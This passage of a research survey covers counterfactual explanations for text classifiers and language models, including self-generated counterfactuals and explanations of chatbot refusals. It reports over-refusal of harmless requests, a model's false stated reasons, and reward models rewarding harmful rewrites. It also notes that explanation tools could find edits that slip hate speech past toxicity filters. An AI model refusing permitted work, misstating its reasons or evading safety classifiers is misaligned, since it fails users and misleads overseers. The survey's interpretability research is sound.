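The flip rates are excellent, but the edits are not small, since 17.3% of a 230-word review is about 40 words. The fluency figures are also somewhat suspect, because the editor is a version of T5, the model used to measure fluency. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, the fluency ratio was 0.95 for MiCE's edits and 1.01 for the human edits, which would make MiCE's text more predictable than the people's.

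MiCE can still be very informative. One favourable review ended with the rating "7/10". Changing that to "4/10" was enough for the predictor to classify the review as negative, although the rest was full of praise. Ross and colleagues then looked at about 900 very small edits and found that MiCE was unusually likely to remove "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" to make a review negative, and "4/10" to make one positive. The predictor had apparently learned to rely on the score when a review included one, and could then ignore the rest of the text.

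Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE is slow, taking about 15 seconds per film review, and that its edits may include changes that aren't needed to flip the prediction. One could undo those changes, but undoing part of an edit may break the sentence, which infilling was meant to prevent.

### Other ways to find the edit

CLOSS, from Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, brings back the optimisation that Wachter and colleagues used for numbers. A word can't change by a small amount, but its embedding can. CLOSS therefore looks for new embeddings $e'_j$ that minimise

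$$\text{CE}(M(E'), y') + \sum_j |e'_j - e_j|.$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, falls as the classifier $M$ becomes more confident in the new label $y'$. The second term favors leaving most embeddings unchanged. The resulting embeddings usually don't correspond to any words, so a language model turns them into 30 candidate words for each position.

CLOSS then chooses a combination of candidates, accounting for interactions between them. It tries many random sets of replacements and compares the average effect of the sets that include a given replacement with that of the sets that don't. The difference estimates a Shapley value, as in SHAP, but for the new words instead of the original ones. Finally, CLOSS searches for a combination that flips the label, starting with the highest-valued replacements.

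On film reviews of up to 100 words, CLOSS could change at most 15% of the tokens. It failed to flip a BERT classifier's label in 4.1% of cases and changed 2.8% of the tokens on average. When Pope and Fern replaced the Shapley estimates with a measure of the classifier's sensitivity to each token by itself, the failure rate rose to 11.6% and the average edit to 5.1% of the tokens. This is good evidence that accounting for combinations of tokens helps to find smaller edits. The reviews averaged 57 words, so CLOSS usually changed only one or two. MiCE made about 40 changes per review. Its reviews and classifier were different, but the contrast suggests that many of those changes were unnecessary.

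CLOSS needs access to the classifier's internals and can only replace words, not insert or delete them. Pope and Fern noticed that it sometimes replaced an opinion with a non-word, possibly because it could not delete the opinion.

TIGTEC, from Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023), in *TIGTEC*, edits one important token at a time. It masks the token, asks a BERT-type model for likely replacements, and gives each resulting text $x'$ the cost

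$$-\big(p(y' \mid x') - \alpha\, d(x, x')\big).$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's probability for the new label, $d$ is the difference in meaning according to a separate language model, and $\alpha$ sets how much that difference counts. TIGTEC continues from the text with the best trade-off between $p$ and $d$ so far, even if it is an earlier one. After each edit, it can also recalculate which tokens are important, which is sensible because importance can change abruptly. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, "advertisement" went from the most important word in a question to the least important after one other word was deleted.

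The order of infilling also matters. MiCE's editor fills gaps from left to right. *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) starts with the gap where the language model is most certain, so that the difficult gaps have more context. The paper reports that this method needs fewer edits and less time than MiCE.

*A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) describes TCE-SEARCH, which needs only black-box access to the classifier. It replaces, inserts and deletes words, and discards any text that is much less predictable than the original, as measured by a language model. It starts from the nearest training text that already has the desired label, so it always has a valid answer, and it looks for closer ones for as long as the user allows.

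One of TCE-SEARCH's edits changed "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" to "never entertaining". This made the sentence negative by replacing a negative word with a positive one, an edit that a method giving each word a fixed contribution would not make. In a comparison on four sets of reviews and tweets, TCE-SEARCH's counterfactuals were closer to the originals than MiCE's in meaning and sentence structure. But MiCE changed fewer words on two of the four sets. On one of these, Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, MiCE changed 27% of the words and TCE-SEARCH changed 56%.

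### Edits with a name

Readers can't always tell from a list of changed words how the text's meaning has changed. CAT (Contrastive Attributed explanations for Text) also uses separate classifiers to label the attributes, such as a topic, that an edit has added or removed.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, choose the attribute first and then make the edit. They study reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training to teach it to produce high-scoring responses. A single score means little, but a reward model that compares two responses to the same prompt is in effect a classifier with two labels. A counterfactual is a rewritten response that reverses the model's preference.

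The method uses a list of 15 attributes, including harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, OpenAI's GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response. It then rewrites the response by changing those words, making the preferred response worse in that respect or the rejected one better. The reward model then scores every rewrite. Rewrites that don't reverse the preference suggest that the attribute mattered less.

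On a set of harmlessness comparisons, the method found at least one counterfactual for both responses in 69% of cases, compared with 26% for the better of two alternatives. On a set with much longer responses, the rate was only 33%. Of the three reward models, the one trained on the harmlessness data was the most sensitive to harmlessness on that set, which is some evidence that the method works.

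Some changes that made a response worse raised its score from the reward models. One prompt was a question about betting on dog fights, and the reward model rightly preferred a response that avoided the question. But its score for that response went up when GPT-4o made the response disrespectful to the user. Its score for the rejected response also went up when GPT-4o added details on how to spot a winning dog, in one case by enough to reverse the preference.

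A rewrite may change more than the attribute it is named after. The rewrites of the harmlessness data were substantial, with an average edit distance of 0.65. If GPT-4o makes a response less clear and also longer, any change in the reward model's score may be due to the length.

### The explanation now depends on the editor

Ross and colleagues' experiments show how much the editor affects the length of an explanation. When they skipped the editor's training, the average edit grew from 17.3% of the text to 36.0%, with the same classifier and the same film reviews.

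An editor that proposes only likely words may never try a misspelling or a string of symbols, even if the classifier reacts to them. A search can therefore fail even when a small change would alter the classifier's output, and a successful search finds only the smallest change among those the editor proposed. Running the classifier on the edited text still confirms that the edit is valid, but not that it is representative.

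Delaunay and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to explain one black box with another. They compared methods that edit words directly with methods that turn the whole text into a list of numbers, alter the numbers and turn them back into text. One of their direct methods, Growing Net, is very simple. It looks up synonyms, antonyms and more general or specific terms in WordNet, an electronic thesaurus, and replaces one random word, then two, then three, until the label changes. These are the shares of labels flipped for a DistilBERT classifier, on 100 texts from each data set:

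| Method | How it edits | Fake news | Spam | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | masks words | 100% | 56% | 98% |
| Growing Net | thesaurus | 88% | 84% | 90% |
| Growing Language | similar words from a language model | 77% | 17% | 92% |
| Polyjuice | fine-tuned GPT-2 | 21% | 16% | 29% |
| xSPELLS | alters numbers | 77% | 91% | 91% |
| cfGAN | alters numbers | 9% | 3% | 48% |

The thesaurus method performed about as well as the best of the complicated methods, and its edits stayed closer to the original text. Polyjuice scored low partly because it is designed to generate general variations on a sentence without using the classifier.

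This doesn't settle the question for MiCE, which Delaunay and colleagues left out because it takes too much computation. They still count it as partly transparent because it searches among words. The texts they tested were very short, averaging between 12 and 21 words. A thesaurus suits film reviews because most words of praise have an opposite, but it may work much less well on the prompts that a safety filter blocks, where words like "explosive" and "password" have none.

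Newer methods ask a large language model to rewrite the text instead of using a specialised editor. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods on a BERT classifier, including HotFlip, CLOSS, Polyjuice and FIZLE, which prompts a general-purpose model such as GPT-4. The methods that used the classifier's internals to choose replacements flipped labels effectively. The language models wrote more natural text but often failed to flip the label.

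Language models have improved a great deal since then, but better writing may not solve this. A model that rewrites a review once, without seeing the classifier's output, has to guess where the threshold is. An obvious remedy is to let it write several versions and try them on the classifier, as MiCE and TCE-SEARCH do. McAleese and Keane likewise recommend combining the two approaches. (Asking a model to explain its *own* decision in this way raises further problems.)

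### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

HotFlip was designed to find adversarial examples. It uses the classifier's gradients to estimate which replacement would change the score most, and searches for a few replacements that together flip the label. McAleese and Keane included it in a comparison of explanation methods, which shows how similar adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are.

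An adversarial example $x'$ of a text $x$ has to change the classifier's label, as a counterfactual does, but it must also satisfy

$$h(x') = h(x),$$

where $h$ is the label a person would give. So by definition every adversarial example that is close enough to the original is also a counterfactual, and nothing in the original problem excludes it. The classifier and the person can disagree in another way too, as with the shortened questions:

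| | Classifier's label changes | Classifier's label stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Person's label changes or disappears** | "best" becomes "worst" | the question becomes "did" |
| **Person's label stays** | adversarial example | harmless rewording |

No program can compute $h$ exactly, so attackers approximate it. They may require the new sentence to be similar in meaning, or each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. Pope and Fern turned several attacks into counterfactual methods just by removing these requirements. This reduced the failure rate of one attack, BAE, from 69% to 17% on film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier.

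Ross and colleagues argue that existing attacks can't produce contrastive explanations because many rely on changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrase. This is a fair objection to attacks that can only paraphrase, but Pope and Fern's results show that much of the difference between attacks and contrastive explanations comes from the constraints rather than the search.

Requiring natural text doesn't separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples either. MiCE changed a classifier's label for a glowing review by replacing "7/10" with "4/10". The edited text is fluent and most people would still call it positive, so it arguably counts as an adversarial example. It is also one of the most useful explanations MiCE produced, because it exposed a fault in the classifier. An edit that changes the classifier's label can reveal an error if people would keep their own label, or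 show agreement if they would change it too.

An edit can flip the label and still be useless if it doesn't show what the classifier responds to. For example, cfGAN flipped the label of the sentence about Polanski by changing it to "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all". A practical test is whether the same change also works on other texts, because a change that flips only one text probably depends on some peculiarity of that text. Changing the film ratings passed a test of this kind, since MiCE did so repeatedly across hundreds of reviews.

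The overlap also means a good explanation tool can help an attacker. Ross and colleagues warn that someone could use MiCE to find the smallest edit that gets hate speech past a toxicity classifier.

### What people think of the edits

Automatic measures of fluency can be badly wrong, so human judgments matter. Delaunay and colleagues used a GPT model to measure how predictable each text was, and cfGAN scored as the most plausible of the six methods, despite that sentence about Polanski.

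Pope and Fern asked eight people to rank edits of 100 short film reviews by grammar. The average rank was 1.54 for CLOSS, 1.68 for an attack called BERT-Attack, and 2.50 for HotFlip. The difference between CLOSS and HotFlip was statistically significant. *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification* (Yang, Kenny and colleagues, 2020) explained a classifier that predicted mergers and acquisitions. Experts rated its edits as more plausible and reasonable than HotFlip's, but HotFlip is a weak baseline because it isn't designed to produce natural text.

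Central bank statements, whose wording can move markets, are a harder test. In the 2024 thesis *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek applied three kinds of editor to sentences from the committee that sets US interest rates. Fluent English speakers judged the grammar, and central bank employees, including staff of the Federal Reserve Board, judged whether the edits were realistic. Both groups preferred edits that changed little. The central bank employees also found sentences that misused a technical term less plausible than sentences that left such terms out, and Dobiczek concludes that the editors may not handle the field's vocabulary well enough.

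Most of the automatic measures in that study did not correlate with the human ratings of fluency or plausibility. The size of the edit was an exception, at least for fluency. But Benoit Cea (2026) objects that existing methods measure size the same way in every field, and that researchers have developed them mostly for English. In a central bank's statement, replacing one word can matter more than rewriting a whole clause.

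These surveys asked people whether the edited texts were grammatical, plausible or reasonable. A more direct test of an explanation would be to show people some edits and ask them to predict how the classifier will label a new text.

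## Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A large language model can classify a text and also write the edit that would have changed its answer, so it doesn't need a separate editor. Researchers call the result a self-generated counterfactual. Producing one takes one more request and only black-box access. Researchers hope the model has information about its own decisions that an outsider could get only by trial and error.

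The usual procedure has three steps:

1. The model classifies a text.
2. The user names a different answer and asks for a minimal edit that would have led the model to give it.
3. The model classifies the edited text in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains neither the original text nor the request for an edit.

The edit is valid if the model gives the new answer in step 3. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review that calls a film dull and predictable. The model labels it negative, rewrites it to call the film engaging and enjoyable, and labels the new version positive.

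An example from Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, shows how the procedure can fail. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a problem about a box of sweets. The box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. The model correctly answered 16. When they asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. In a fresh context, the model answered 26. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.)

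### Why the context has to be fresh

A counterfactual explanation describes what the model would have answered if it had received the edited text instead of the original. If the model can still see the earlier conversation, its first answer and the answer the user wanted can each influence its response to the edited text.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven models both ways. The table gives the percentage of valid edits for four of them, first in a fresh context and then with the conversation visible:

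| Task | Llama 70B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 90 → 77 | 84 → 90 | 84 → 67 | 84 → 66 |
| Income above $50,000 | 67 → 99 | 53 → 99 | 100 → 100 | 34 → 50 |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88 → 71 | 82 → 100 | 75 → 92 | 77 → 96 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94 → 86 | 98 → 99 | 99 → 99 | 92 → 54 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87 → 69 | 84 → 98 | 23 → 29 | 72 → 95 |
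| School mathematics | 13 → 61 | 0 → 86 | 6 → 85 | 3 → 54 |

The biggest differences are in mathematics, probably because the number the user asked for is still in the conversation and the model can repeat it. Testing these edits in the same conversation would suggest that Mistral nearly always succeeds, when it never does. In other cases, the visible conversation makes edits look worse than they are.

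The mathematics task is also stricter than the others, because the edit has to change the model's answer to one particular number. The edit to the sweets problem changed the answer from 16 to 26, and would have been valid if the task had accepted any different answer.

Telling a model to disregard what it has seen is no substitute for a fresh context. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models yes-or-no decisions about people whose race and gender the prompt stated. They then compared the answers with those of a fresh copy that had never seen this information. The table shows the average distance between the two, measured in the logarithm of the odds of "yes":

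| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you had not known them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only this version, which leaves them out | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those of the fresh copy. The third row, in which the model is asked directly for a counterfactual about itself, is the most relevant here and has the largest errors.

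Letting the model see its first answer while it writes the edit can help, though. In Kalyvas and colleagues' experiments, this gave the highest share of valid edits in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. The model still made the final classification without the history.

### Valid or small, but rarely both

A valid edit can change far more than it needs to. The size of the smallest valid edit to ordinary text is usually unknown, because nobody can try every possible edit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using inputs with only two to four features, few enough to try every combination.

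One task was to say whether a person earns more than $50,000, given one of 80 ages and one of 24 levels of education (1,920 possible people). Another was to say whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 houses). The third was to say whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 patients). The researchers turned every combination into a short description and recorded the model's answer. For any input, they could then look up the nearest one that got the other answer, which is the true smallest counterfactual whether or not the model's answers are correct.

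They measured the distance between two inputs as

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range}_k},$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $\text{range}_k$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of feature $k$. For example, floor area runs from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so taking 500 square feet off a house is a change of (500/9,500)/4, or about 0.013. Removing one bathroom is a change of (1/3)/4, or about 0.083. The excess distance of a valid edit is its distance from the original minus that of the smallest counterfactual.

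Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. They first asked for any edit that would change the model's answer. Separately, they asked for the smallest such edit and explained how they would measure its size. These are averages over the seven models:

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, any edit | 97% | 96% | 98% |
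| Valid, smallest edit | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Excess distance, any edit | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Excess distance, smallest edit | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exactly the smallest, any edit | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly the smallest, smallest edit | 18% | 12% | 14% |

When models were not asked for minimal edits, their edits nearly always worked but were much too large. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of floors and of every kind of room. Such a large edit reveals little about which changes were needed.

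When the models had to make the smallest edit, most of their edits were too small to change the answer. The low excess distances in this condition are less impressive than they look, because they cover only valid edits, and a tiny edit is valid mainly when the original input was already close to the point where the answer changes.

This pattern is what one would expect from someone who knows that large houses cost more but doesn't know where the model's prediction changes. That person can safely make the house very large or very small when any edit is allowed, but when the edit has to be small, they can only reduce the floor area a little without knowing whether that is enough.

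Mayne and colleagues checked several other explanations. The results were similar with three other measures of distance and 20 rewordings of each request. They also asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under all 50, so random variation in the answers was not the main problem. Some models had trouble with the distance formula, choosing the nearest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time. But o3 chose correctly every time and still produced valid small edits for only 32% to 50% of inputs, depending on the task.

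The researchers also read 30 of the reasoning texts that a DeepSeek-R1 model wrote before answering. In these texts, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the edited input. It reasoned about what makes houses expensive, as if the question were about the housing market. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan with instructions to imagine seeing each candidate in a new conversation, predict its answer and adjust the edit. The share of valid edits rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the model's predictions were often wrong.

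### Larger and newer models

In tests by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, larger models mostly produced valid edits more often than smaller ones, although the researchers write that smaller models tend to do so more often. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six tasks. When the models simply had to write an edit, the larger one produced more valid edits in 12 of the 18 comparisons and the smaller one in five, with one tie.

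Kalyvas and colleagues found a much clearer effect of model size. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The share of valid edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. On film reviews, the Llama models' success rate rose from 3% for the smallest to 80% for the one with 8 billion parameters, but only to 82% for the largest.

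This may be why Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more capable models, as their smallest had 27 billion parameters. A very small model may struggle to write a sensible edit at all. Once a model can do that, it still has difficulty knowing how large a change it needs, and extra size may not help much.

The high success rates on film reviews are compatible with Mayne and colleagues' results, although Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits. A model can turn a negative review positive by replacing every criticism with praise, and nobody knows how many of those replacements were necessary. The largest Qwen model changed about 22% of a review's text on average. Edits that look modest may be much larger than necessary, since the search method CLOSS needed far smaller ones, although it was tested with a different classifier and different reviews.

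The seven models Mayne and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), in which models were asked to predict their own behavior instead of editing inputs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were better than smaller models at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not detectably better at predicting behavior particular to themselves.

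Changing the prompt doesn't reliably help. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked models to first name the words behind their answer and then alter only those. This raised Mistral 24B's success in mathematics from 0% to over 70%, but lowered Llama 70B's success on decisions about people from 90% to 47%. With a similar prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues got edits that were usually smaller and closer to the words people had marked as important, but that didn't consistently change the model's answer more often.

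In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o to name the most important words in a review, either directly or after writing a counterfactual. To test the choice, they masked the named words, had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and checked whether its classification changed. For single words in short film reviews, writing a counterfactual first raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 69%. On product reviews it made almost no difference.

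Each data set had only 100 reviews, so GPT-4o's improvement amounts to seven reviews. As with any infilling, the new words alone may have changed the answer. Without a comparison with randomly chosen words, it is hard to tell how much the model's choice contributed.

### What a failure shows

An edit may fail because the model has no access to its own decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get another. It may also fail because the model writes the edit a typical reader would expect to work. Both can be true, since a model without access to its boundary would have to rely on general knowledge. But a model could also have some access and fail to use it, because its training rewarded writing plausible text but not predicting its own answers.

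A successful edit doesn't settle the matter either. If a model replaces "terrible" with "great" and its label changes, it may only know how most classifiers treat those words. Better evidence comes from cases where the two accounts predict different things:

| Test | With access to its own boundary | With only general expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Another model writes the edit | It works less often | It works about as often |
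| The question is about AI models in general | Predictions get worse | Predictions stay about the same |
| The boundary is in an unusual place | The edit fits the boundary | The edit fits the usual place |
| Further training moves the boundary | The edits change with it | The edits stay the same |

The film-review classifier that relied on ratings such as "7/10" would be a good case for the third test. A typical reader would expect the counterfactual to change the praise. If a model behaved like this classifier and its counterfactual changed only the rating, that answer would reflect real information about its own behavior.

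Blandfort and Pawar ran the second test on predictions of behavior, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of only 0.24 with their actual behavior. Asking instead about "capable AI agents in general" raised the correlation to 0.28, and using other models' predictions about themselves raised it to 0.35. This is strong evidence that models rely on general expectations when they predict their own behavior, at least without special training.

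Evidence from comparisons between models is more mixed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Both improved, but a model trained on another model's record predicted that model's behavior as well as that model did itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds instead that trained models explain themselves better than other models can, including when explaining what happens after part of the input is removed.

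Even without such training, models have a small advantage in explaining their own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to explain their answers, and had other models use the explanations to predict the original models' answers to similar cases. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. So only a little of the benefit seems to depend on which model writes the explanation.

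The fourth test has produced conflicting results too. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behavior also changes that behavior, so the model partly describes how it used to behave. But *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model can describe its changed behavior better than the behavior in its training data. Models may therefore be able to learn this kind of self-knowledge, even if they mostly lack it by default.

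### One more query

A self-generated counterfactual is a hypothesis about the model, and one more query in a fresh context can test it. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about their trained predictors. A single query may mislead if the model's answers vary. In their evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses for each edit.

In one of their cases, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. The hypothesis was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. After they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it misread the function in only 1 of 30.

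The same kind of test can expose a false reason. Mayne, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A model's stated reasons for refusing a request can be checked in the same way if they imply how it would respond to a different request.

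Testing can also ease the trade-off between validity and size. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) let a model revise its edit repeatedly, using feedback that includes the classifier's confidence. They report a better balance of validity and size than three earlier methods. The six-step plan for DeepSeek-R1 had a similar loop, but the model had to predict the result of each test.

For a single number, the search can be very short. Suppose a model's counterfactual for a 10,000-square-foot house is that it would count as cheap at 2,000 square feet, and a query confirms this. If the answer changes only once between those two sizes, four more queries are enough to locate the change to within 500 square feet. Each query tests the midpoint of the remaining range, so the first is at 6,000 and the second at 4,000 or 8,000.

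## Explaining refusals by a generative model

A model that labels reviews has only a few possible answers, so it is easy to tell whether an edit has changed its answer. A chatbot instead writes a response that may differ each time, and someone has to decide whether it is a refusal. People are most likely to want an explanation when a model refuses a harmless request, a mistake researchers call over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that declined to say how to blow up a balloon.

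### Why a refusal is harder to explain than a label

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates explicit refusals, which contain a phrase such as "I can't help with that", from implicit ones, which the reader has to infer. Some responses discuss the request at length before declining it, and others help with only part of it. Many researchers detect refusals by checking whether a response starts with "I'm sorry" or similar words, but this check misses some of these kinds of refusal.

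Using another language model as the judge is more flexible, but judges can label the same response differently. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two judge models sorted responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers, and agreed on 89.1% of the responses they both labeled. An edit can therefore seem to change a model's decision when only the judge's label has changed.

The model's decision can also change when the prompt stays the same. A language model usually picks each token at random, favoring the more likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt 20 times at a range of temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label across runs. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most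 likely token, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging.

For most prompts, all 20 responses got the same label, and the exceptions tended to be doubtful cases. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label for 89.3% of requests involving copyrighted text, but for none of the requests about self-harm. So if a model refuses to print some song lyrics but agrees after an edit to the prompt, the edit may not be the reason, because the model might also have agreed if given the original prompt again.

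Refusals also depend on the order and structure of the prompt. "Translate 'How do I pick a lock?' into German" asks for a translation, but without its first word it looks more like a request for help with a lock. In a conversation, the cause may lie several messages back, where an explanation based only on the last message would miss it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 30 scenarios with 20 requests each, all harmless in context. The share of requests that DeepSeek-R1 answered in full fell from 70% over the first few turns to 56% over all 20. Yuan and colleagues think unexpected responses early in a conversation made later refusals more likely.

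### From single responses to a rate

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, solve the first two problems by treating the language model and a classifier of its output as one system. They run a prompt many times, classify every response and combine the results into a single score. For refusals, the natural score would be the refusal rate,

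$$r(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(y_i),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the responses to prompt $S$, and $c$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is then an irreducible set of parts of the prompt whose masking brings this rate from above a threshold, which the user chooses, down to the threshold or below. The parts can be words, sentences or whole documents. Masking leaves them in order, which helps with the third problem, although it can still break a sentence.

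The explanation depends on the choice of threshold. Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, and the stories had negative sentiment on average. Without "horrible", the average was positive, so the word explains the negative average. But many of the new stories were still negative, so it would not explain why the model ever writes a negative story about a dog. Someone explaining a refusal likewise has to decide whether the edited prompt should get an answer most of the time or almost every time.

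Their algorithm, PCE-1, works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt $n$ times and compute the rate. Stop if it does not exceed the threshold.
2. Mask each part on its own with underscores, and run each masked prompt $n$ times.
3. Record every part whose masking brings the rate down to the threshold or below. Each of these is an explanation by itself.
4. Combine the remaining parts into pairs, then triples and so on. Within each size, start with the parts whose masking lowered the rate the most.
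5. When masking a set works, record the set and skip all larger sets that contain it.

In their experiments, the search stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds. Unlike SEDC, PCE-1 tries every set of words of one size before trying larger sets, so small early drops cannot make it miss a shorter explanation. This requires many runs. With 17 words and 100 runs per test, the first two steps take 1,800 responses, and testing all the pairs could take another 13,600.

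### Headlines, toxicity and stories

Goethals and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both are base models, which continue a text and have not yet been trained to answer or decline requests. The tests covered political leaning, toxicity and sentiment but not refusals, and no published study appears to have used the method on refusals since.

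In the first case, the models continued news headlines into articles, and a classifier labeled each article left, center or right. The researchers generated explanations for headlines that led to right-leaning articles in more than 5 of 10 runs. For "IMF warns of ongoing inflation risk to global economy", all ten of Llama's articles leaned right, but none did after the researchers masked "economy". Most explanations were a single word.

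They then checked whether the words mattered in other headlines. They took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines, and picked the 100 new headlines that contained the most of them. OLMo's articles leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for 100 random ones. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the rate fell to 31.4%.

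The first comparison is good evidence that the explanations identify something general, but that could be the topic of the headlines as much as their wording. Replacing words with synonyms is a better test of wording because the topic stays the same, but the researchers did not replace 20 *other* words for comparison. They did run a similar comparison on sentiment by paraphrasing sentences in story prompts. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered the average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the reduction did not depend on which sentences were paraphrased.

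Masking a single sentence of a story prompt is sometimes not enough. One story prompt was an argument in which "rights" had been replaced with "dog ownership". To bring OLMo's average negative sentiment from 0.99 to zero, the algorithm had to mask two sentences, one calling any infringement on dog ownership immoral and the other condemning coercion against a person's dog. Explanations for stories averaged just over two sentences.

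For toxicity, Goethals and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each and explained those that most often led to toxic text. They also had another model write new prompts around five words taken at random from the explanations. OLMo's responses to these were toxic 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the words came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts. With 100 samples in each group and a lot of variation, the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance.

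The method cannot explain behavior that stays the same regardless of the prompt. For one headline about Al Jazeera, all ten of Llama's articles leaned right and the search found no explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that this failure is informative, because it suggests that the cause lies in the model, not the prompt. The same would apply to a chatbot that declined nearly every request.

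### When chance looks like an explanation

The toxicity results show how easily random variation can produce an explanation. One prompt was the start of a 17-word news sentence about the website Breitbart and the Confederate flag. OLMo's continuations were toxic in 6 of 100 runs, just above the cut-off of 5. A word counted as an explanation if masking it reduced the number of toxic runs to 5 or fewer.

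Suppose masking had no effect at all and the true rate stayed at 6%. The probability of seeing 5 or fewer toxic continuations in 100 runs would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}\,0.06^k\,0.94^{100-k} \approx 0.44.$$

Each word would therefore have a 44% chance of passing as an explanation. Among 17 words, seven or eight would pass on average. At least five would pass 93% of the time, which is enough to fill the algorithm's quota with words that had no effect.

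The actual results were more extreme. Masking "call" or "Confederate" brought the number to 0, and masking "Breitbart", "flag" or "high" brought it to 1. At a true rate of 6%, a word has a 0.2% chance of scoring 0, so two zeros among 17 words would be very unlikely by chance. But "call" has no obvious connection with toxicity. Masking *any* word may make the model less likely to write something toxic, perhaps because a sentence with a blank in it looks like a school exercise.

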